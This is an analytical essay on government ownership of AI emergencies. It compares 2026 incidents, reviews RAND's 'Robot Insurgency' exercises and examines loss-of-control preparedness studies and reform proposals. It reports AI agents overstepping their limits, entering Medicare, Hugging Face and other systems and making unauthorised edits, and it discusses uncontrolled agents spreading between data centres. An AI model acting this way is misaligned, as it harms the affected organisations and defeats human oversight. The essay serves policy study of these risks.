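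Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Government staff had been worrying that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Also on 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review that it would lead. The review was to make recommendations on "roles and responsibilities and escalation pathways", which suggests that the government had doubts about its own part as well as OpenAI's. By the end of the month the government had also ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

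### What OpenAI told the Australian parliament

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, SBS News reported, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again in person at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He said it had learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information. The same hesitation can keep a minister from declaring an emergency, and in this case it caused a 29-day delay.

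OpenAI sent its formal notice to a public inbox even though it had contacts in the Australian government. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, in early September, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for roughly three weeks by then.

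The police had the opposite problem. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The agency best placed to make a report was busy checking its server. This is a small example of a pull system.

Accounts of how many government systems the agents entered range from three to at least five, partly because some count only federal ones. Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, but his government's statement called it unacceptable. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, and it reportedly planned a new regulator and a duty to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). But it did not publish the review's findings (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*,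 2026), so the public cannot tell what the reviewers concluded about the nine days.

### Twenty visa applications

The visa incident was the least harmful of the four and the least publicly documented. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 temporary visa applications between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. MeriTalk does not report when anyone first noticed the applications or when the State Department found out. The public knew by 17 October, four to six months after the first application, when Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, discussed the incident on television.

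Clayton said that the government had "immediately" told Anthropic to help, but he was counting from when the government learned of the problem, so his remark does not show how long the whole response took. It is also unclear what needed patching. Clayton used the incident to make a point about AI products that hack websites, but sending an incomplete form is a nuisance that does not require breaking into anything.

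He wanted Americans to see the government as "the cop on the beat", but the administration left the repairs to the company that had caused the problem, much as American law did with oil spills before 1990. That seems reasonable for 20 bad forms, but it would be riskier after a serious attack, when the government would need to know for itself whether the company had found every affected system.

### The benefits system goes offline

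DWP pays the state pension and most working-age benefits in the United Kingdom. It took several online services down as a precaution on the evening of Thursday 26 November and announced disruption the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). It later confirmed that the cause was an attack.

DWP did better than the ministry in the first invented attack. That ministry saw only a broken computer system in its benefits office and called the contractor. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reported that Burnham told MPs the department had put a "well-rehearsed plan" into action. DWP's experts worked with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps departments defend themselves. The department assigned 600 extra people to its telephone lines and kept paying benefits and pensions as normal. It also promised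 not to penalise claimants who missed appointments because of the attack.

Restoring the services took longer than shutting them down. Universal credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online after six days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). The state pension and child maintenance services returned about a week after the attack, though HeadTopics' *DWP Restores Online Systems Following AI-Driven Cyber Attack* reported that some functions were still missing.

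The division of work was fairly clear. DWP ran the response, the cyber centres supplied expertise, and Burnham dealt with parliament and ordered reviews. He asked for an urgent investigation of the attack, an expert-led review at DWP, and a check of every department's defences by the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). According to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, it was not obvious how the urgent investigation would differ from what normally follows an attack on the government.

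The speed of the response is hard to judge without knowing when the attackers first got in. Burnham spoke only of what officials saw "when the attack became apparent", which could have been minutes or months after it started. The department said it had no evidence that anyone had lost data, although some of the affected systems held personal information.

The government also gave different accounts of the AI involvement on the same day. Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, and then that "we are confirming" an AI-enabled attack. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI involvement. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, said the government believed the attack was AI-enabled. None of them explained whether people had used AI as an aid or an AI agent had carried out the attack. The government did not name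 the agency that had made the assessment.

The uncertainty about AI did not delay the response, because DWP could disconnect its services whatever the attacker was. If Britain had had an AI emergency body whose powers began only once officials had established that AI was responsible, it would still have been waiting for a clear finding four days after the shutdown. A trigger based on damage would have let it act on the first evening.

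### Comparing the delays

| Incident | When it began | Who noticed, and when | When the government knew | When the public knew | Who led the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Unclear | 16 July | Unclear; OpenAI and private groups published the findings |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September | 24 September | Services Australia for the repair, PM&C for the review |
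| US visa applications | May | Unclear | Unclear | By 17 October | Anthropic, on the administration's instructions |
| DWP | Unclear | The government, by 26 November | 26 November | 27 November | DWP, with the cyber centres |

The Medicare breach is the only incident with enough dates to show how much each cause contributed to the delay. News of it took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For the first 54 days apparently nobody knew about the breach, for the next 29 only OpenAI knew, and for the last nine officials were passing the news up through the government. So about nine-tenths of the delay came before any public body could have acted on a warning.

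A named owner would have helped with the last nine days. If OpenAI had emailed an office with that job and a night shift, the prime minister could have known within a day. But the office would still have learned of the breach 83 days late. An obvious place to call might have slightly shortened the 29 days before OpenAI wrote, although Kwon explained that the company wanted more facts, which a contact point would not have supplied. A legal deadline for notice would also have had a limited effect. Under a 15-day limit like California's, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but the 54 days before 12 August would have been the same.

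The DWP attack fits the case for a named owner better. The department knew it owned the services, could switch them off without asking anybody, and had practised doing so. But this was the easiest kind of ownership, because there was only one victim and its decision affected only its own systems. If the attackers had also hit a bank and a hospital trust, DWP's plan would not have covered them.

The portal breach gives some support to those who stress capacity. Services Australia had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, but the portal's defences did not keep the agent out and nobody noticed what it had done. Kwon accepted that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He also suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, but it also suits the company whose agent got in. At least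 one delay could probably have been fixed for very little money, by connecting the tip-off inbox to the operations centre.

The discovery of the Medicare breach is the best evidence for overlapping responsibility. Hugging Face detected an attack on its own systems and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that followed the revelations about Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach within four weeks of Hugging Face's announcement. An organization that did not depend on OpenAI for information had caught one attack, which helped to reveal another.

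Another outside group, the Nightingale Collective, reconstructed a separate incident that began in May, in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a disused German-language programming site. The site had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, so it must have had few regular users to raise the alarm. In these cases the useful duplication came from private organisations, Hugging Face and the Nightingale Collective, and a government that relied on it would have to hope that they kept looking and were willing to publish.

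OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It was still searching its records back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and an incident that neither they nor a victim had noticed would not be counted. Delays in the known cases may therefore be shorter than usual.

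On the day that Burnham spoke to MPs, while DWP was still recovering, Canada also claimed that AI was involved in a breach of its export-permit system, according to *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026), from the security news digest ThreatRoundup. In Britain, hackers had recently attacked software used by supermarkets across Europe, and some meat suppliers' fridges had warmed up. The fashion retailers Next and Asos had each reported unauthorised access to data. LBC's account of these incidents doesn't connect them with each other or with DWP. But somebody has to check for links, and in Britain the obvious candidate is the NCSC. It had already counted more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Burnham.

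## Is an unowned AI emergency likely?

Within one country, somebody would almost certainly take charge of an AI emergency eventually, because problems that nobody else takes on end up with the president or prime minister. The greater risk is a delay of hours or days, and that risk depends on the kind of emergency.

### Waiting for the residual owner

Heads of government usually have enough authority, but they can take time to accept responsibility. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times article saying that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July 2026. By early December, after the attack on the benefits system and the AI Security Institute's warning letter, he had pledged to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI risks. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to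 the Cabinet and was now relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. Four months is quick for a change in a government's priorities, but if a serious attack had come in August, officials would have had to teach him the subject while the attack spread.

Assigning an owner is harder when an emergency crosses borders, because no one has authority over all the heads of government. If AI agents were copying themselves between data centres on four continents, every country could have an owner for its own response, but no one would own the global response. Governments could at most achieve something like unified command.

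### Why the first days could pass without an owner

Governments mostly divide emergencies by cause. The police handle criminal hackers, the armed forces handle enemy attacks and the health department handles epidemics. When nobody knows the cause, each agency can reasonably think another is responsible. Four days after the benefits system went offline, investigators had not established who was behind it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

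A private company may also hold the best evidence about the cause. A developer can search its own logs, recognise its model's typical behaviour and cut off access to the model, but a government needs the company's help to do any of this. In October 2026 Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, was still working out how companies should report incidents and how industry and government should respond, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

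Speed makes both problems worse. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported. These figures measure the length of the tasks rather than how fast an attack spreads, but an attacker whose software can finish longer tasks alone needs fewer people, and the attack can continue while they sleep.

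An attack may also hit several sectors or countries at once, so that no regulator sees more than a part of it. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some of them extremely severe and possibly involving AI worms that copy themselves. The NCSC said in November that Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Governments have long planned for attacks by hostile states, but they know much less about how to respond to a worm that nobody is directing.

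### Why existing bodies might be enough

The case against an unowned AI emergency being likely is that emergency services deal with effects, whatever the cause. A paramedic doesn't need to know whether a driver or a computer caused the crash. DWP disconnected its services before it understood the cause of the attack. Much of the law works the same way. The NCSC grades an incident by the damage, and the American response framework covers every kind of hazard. If somebody used AI to design a virus, hospitals would isolate patients as they would in a natural outbreak.

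People can also prepare for an emergency without knowing what will cause it. Narayan, the AI minister, advised the British public to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". A second account would be equally useful after an AI attack or a botched software update.

A special owner for AI could even slow the response by adding a step. Bracewell notes that the Justice Department's new AI task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges, so prosecutors could have one more call to make on the first night of an attack.

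This argument is strongest when the damage stops by itself, as it does when a hurricane passes, or when the victim can stop it by disconnecting. An AI agent that is still running can wipe a hospital's records again an hour after technicians restore them, so somebody has to find and stop the agent as well as repair the damage. An epidemic also keeps causing harm while responders deal with its effects, and in 2020 the health department's familiarity with those effects was not enough.

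### Four rehearsals of a robot insurgency

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed this kind of emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The scenario belongs to a series about the day after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task as well as a person. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

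In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening abroad, and nobody knew who was behind them. The second half was set a week later, when investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, and they didn't communicate.

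The players wanted to do very different things depending on whom they suspected:

- *China*: treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter China around Taiwan.
- *Terrorists*: build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- *A rogue AI agent*: work with China immediately to lock down networks.

The United States could not easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so the players put great weight on finding out quickly who was behind the attack. But they identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications.

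In all four sessions, players also doubted that the government could shut down robots and other connected machines on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and a shutdown would need help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. In the second half they discussed ways to attack the agents, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect machines. Players said the country had no plan for this emergency and lacked the means to carry one out.

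In the rehearsals, somebody had already called a meeting and gathered the right people, which is the hardest part of closing an ownership gap. The rehearsals are evidence of what an owner would lack, but not of how long it would take to get one. Attribution was important in them partly because the script withheld the culprit's identity for a week. That delay was realistic, since OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible.

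The players' dilemma suggests that naming an owner would not remove every cause of delay. A president who has accepted the job and has every agency waiting for orders may still hold back, because the right move against one culprit would be disastrous against another. Smith and colleagues planned more runs in which players would have better tools for identifying the culprit. Comparing those runs with the first four would show how much of the hesitation came from not knowing who was responsible.

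### What Washington has done since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies: a company's AI speeds up AI research until people lose control of it, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and users get round a public model's safeguards and develop a biological weapon. For each, the paper described a scenario, listed how the government might notice and respond, and looked for gaps.

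This was a desk study, and the researchers claimed only that the scenarios were plausible. In the scenario about losing control, some employees are worried but don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously, a detail that has aged well. The acceleration in that scenario also looks less remote now. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

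The study ended with ten recommendations, and the record on them is mixed:

| What the 2024 study wanted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government inspectors inside AI companies | Six companies have promised external auditors under a voluntary accord |
| A hotline with trained staff | The Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system |
| A unit for AI emergencies | The Force gives advice and is due to expire in February 2027 |
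| Clearer division of responsibility among agencies | More bodies claim a role than in 2024 |

The Force's planned work looks more like policymaking than crisis command. It intends to hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). House Democrat Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, Hindustan Times reported. She has a partisan interest in saying so, but the Force's expiry date supports her point.

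There is also no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, according to another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Governments and companies do not share a way of analysing the danger either. According to the study, containment may fail if an AI system gains significant resources before anyone detects it, so an emergency is easiest to deal with early, when it is also hardest to prove.

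### Thirteen capabilities out of 65

The most direct attempt to compare types of AI emergency is a pilot from August 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked what a government would need to be able to do in each of about 28 imagined crises. They chose the crises to be as varied as possible, without trying to pick the likeliest. The four classes of crisis are loss of control, AI used to concentrate power, AI and biology, and AI and cyberattacks.

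A capability here means an action and its target, such as containing a model that is already in public use. For each crisis, the team asked whether the capability would be relevant, whether the response would fail without it, how much good and harm the capability would do, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. The gap between what a crisis called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. The team's tentative explanation is that existing institutions can absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis but have little to offer in the other two.

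Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 only 28% of the time. In a biological crisis that required three, it would have all of them 73% of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues are right to say they do not hold these results strongly. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. When several scenarios fitted, they chose the more severe ones. Scores also varied as much within a class as between classes, so a particular cyberattack could resemble a loss of control more than it resembled other cyberattacks. They also assumed a generic competent government, whereas real agencies vary and CISA has shrunk sharply.

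One result bears on the debate between those who want a named owner and those who stress capacity. Coordinating institutions ranked near the top under almost every rule the team tried for setting priorities. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, coordination's score fell to 0.04, meaning that it qualified in about one scenario in 25. Containing a deployed model then ranked first, at 0.32. So coordination helps nearly everywhere but seldom changes the course of a crisis by itself, which fits the experience of Deepwater Horizon.

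The pilot also found no body in Britain with the task of working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis, although a separate assessment led by the Cabinet Office in 2026 tested all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities. The government's risk register treats AI as a chronic, slow-moving risk.

### Proposals for an owner

Reformers have proposed at least five arrangements, which can be compared with the features that recurred in earlier successes: a duty to notify, a fixed trigger, an exercised plan, money, and the capacity to act.

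*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, proposes making CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the interagency lead for AI risks. A separate working group under two White House offices would coordinate policy on AI and national security. The paper also recommends contingency plans, regular exercises with companies and a review after each incident. This is the strongest proposal on planning, and it includes money for CAISI. But it lists the lead role under awareness of new risks, not incident response, and the role alone would not let CAISI give orders to companies.

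**A lead for each type of crisis.** Mengesha and colleagues want governments to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and to check their contacts with AI companies, equipment suppliers and foreign regulators. They consider both steps fairly budget-neutral. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built their response networks during the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, not beforehand. The proposal is weakest where it relies on sorting crises by type. RAND's players could not have said in the first week whether they faced an enemy attack or a loss of control, so assigning leads by cause would have left them with two or three. Assigning leads by effect would work better. The cyber agency would lead whenever networks fail and hand over if the cause turns out to be something else.

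*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would explain in writing why the model posed no unacceptable threat to national security, for instance because it could not help a non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in software. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate containment, investigate, and require companies to improve their security.

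That gives officials a duty to notify and a trigger that does not wait for casualties. In the Medicare case, it would have saved about four weeks. However, the proposal covers only models that the public can already use, and the agents in the Hugging Face, Medicare and visa incidents were still in tests or training. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of case for models they use only internally, and after 2026 that extension looks essential. A notice also needs to reach someone who can trace the cause and contain the damage. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws assume such a person exists.

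**A department of AI.** Yerbol Orynbayev, a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, thinks one AI czar cannot do the job. In *We need a Department of AI* (2026), he calls for a fully staffed department with its own agencies to audit companies and fine them. He is mainly worried that another Hugging Face incident would frighten investors and damage the economy. A department could build the expertise that Washington lacks. It would do less to settle who is in command during an emergency, because a secretary for AI would have the same rank as the secretaries responsible for the failing hospitals and power stations. Reorganisation also has drawbacks, as FEMA found when it moved into the Department of Homeland Security.

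Simon wants AI laboratories, cloud companies and regulators to agree on what counts as a reportable AI incident, who preserves the evidence and who may see it. His model is disaster response, where he helped Israeli and Jordanian responders write a joint procedure for using social media in an earthquake and practise it across the border. He has argued elsewhere that the largest cyberattacks need a designated coordinating authority, as disasters do.

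In a cross-border exercise that Simon ran, a rescue team using social media found 95% of the simulated casualties, while a team using conventional methods alone found 86%. This was only one exercise, and it tested a shared channel more than a shared procedure. His idea suits emergencies that cross borders, where nobody can give orders to everyone, but reaching consensus is slow, as the Californian fire services found.

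No proposal has all five features. A 24-hour duty and a lead chosen by the emergency's effects would complement each other, and neither needs a new department. Even together, they would not give whoever is responsible the power to make a company or a data centre act.

### The objection to emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about how American governors could use that power. State emergency laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, though legislators wrote many of them with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. Many of these laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. Fear of AI could tempt officials to declare an emergency before anything has happened.

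Two states limited their governors' emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless legislators extend them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, which made the arguments more partisan. The Cato Institute wants limits on emergency powers over AI in place before officials use such powers. To declare an emergency, officials would need verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and the law would exclude the most sweeping powers.

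It answers the objection that limits slow the response by arguing that a governor could still act in the first hours. This is convincing for the 14-day limit, and British law already sets a shorter one. The required findings are harder to defend, because if a governor must first establish that an AI disrupted the power grid, the state has to wait for the fact that took longest to establish in 2026. Legislators could avoid this by letting officials use ordinary powers based on the damage alone, and requiring the technical finding only for extra powers aimed at AI companies.

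### How likely, by type of emergency

The estimates below give the chance that, if an AI emergency happens, no agency will own it for at least a day after the first credible warning.

| Emergency | Chance of a day or more without an owner | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on one organisation | About 10% | The victim can disconnect its own systems |
| Attack on several sectors at once, in Britain | About 35% | The prime minister can take charge quickly, but somebody has to connect the cases |
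| Attack on several sectors at once, in the United States | About 60% | Three lead agencies and several other claimants sit below the president |
| Outbreak that somebody caused with AI's help | About 50% | The health department has the expertise but little power over other departments |
| Uncontrolled agents spreading between countries | About 80% in any one country | No agreed trigger, and the response depends on companies and other governments |

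These numbers are rough judgements, and any of them could be wrong by 20 points or more. Their order is more reliable, because the pilot's ratings, RAND's rehearsals and the British attack all support it, except in the case of the outbreak. The pilot rates biological crises as comparatively well covered, but in 2020 Britain went more than a month without an owner for one, and its new plans have not yet been tested in a real pandemic. AI would have little to do with that gap in ownership.

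Quiet breaches like the one at Medicare do not fit the table, because nearly all of the delay there came before any public body had a warning. The use of AI to concentrate power does not fit either, because the residual owner might be the person gathering that power. Courts and legislatures would then have to respond, and evidence from hurricanes and bank runs does not show how quickly they would do so.

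The 80% figure for uncontrolled agents is the least certain. It may be too high if the developer recognises its own model. OpenAI moved to contain its agents on the day it identified them, and a company that does this within hours could end the emergency before a government had to take responsibility for it. The figure may be too low if the agents run on a model that somebody downloaded and altered, because no company could switch them off.
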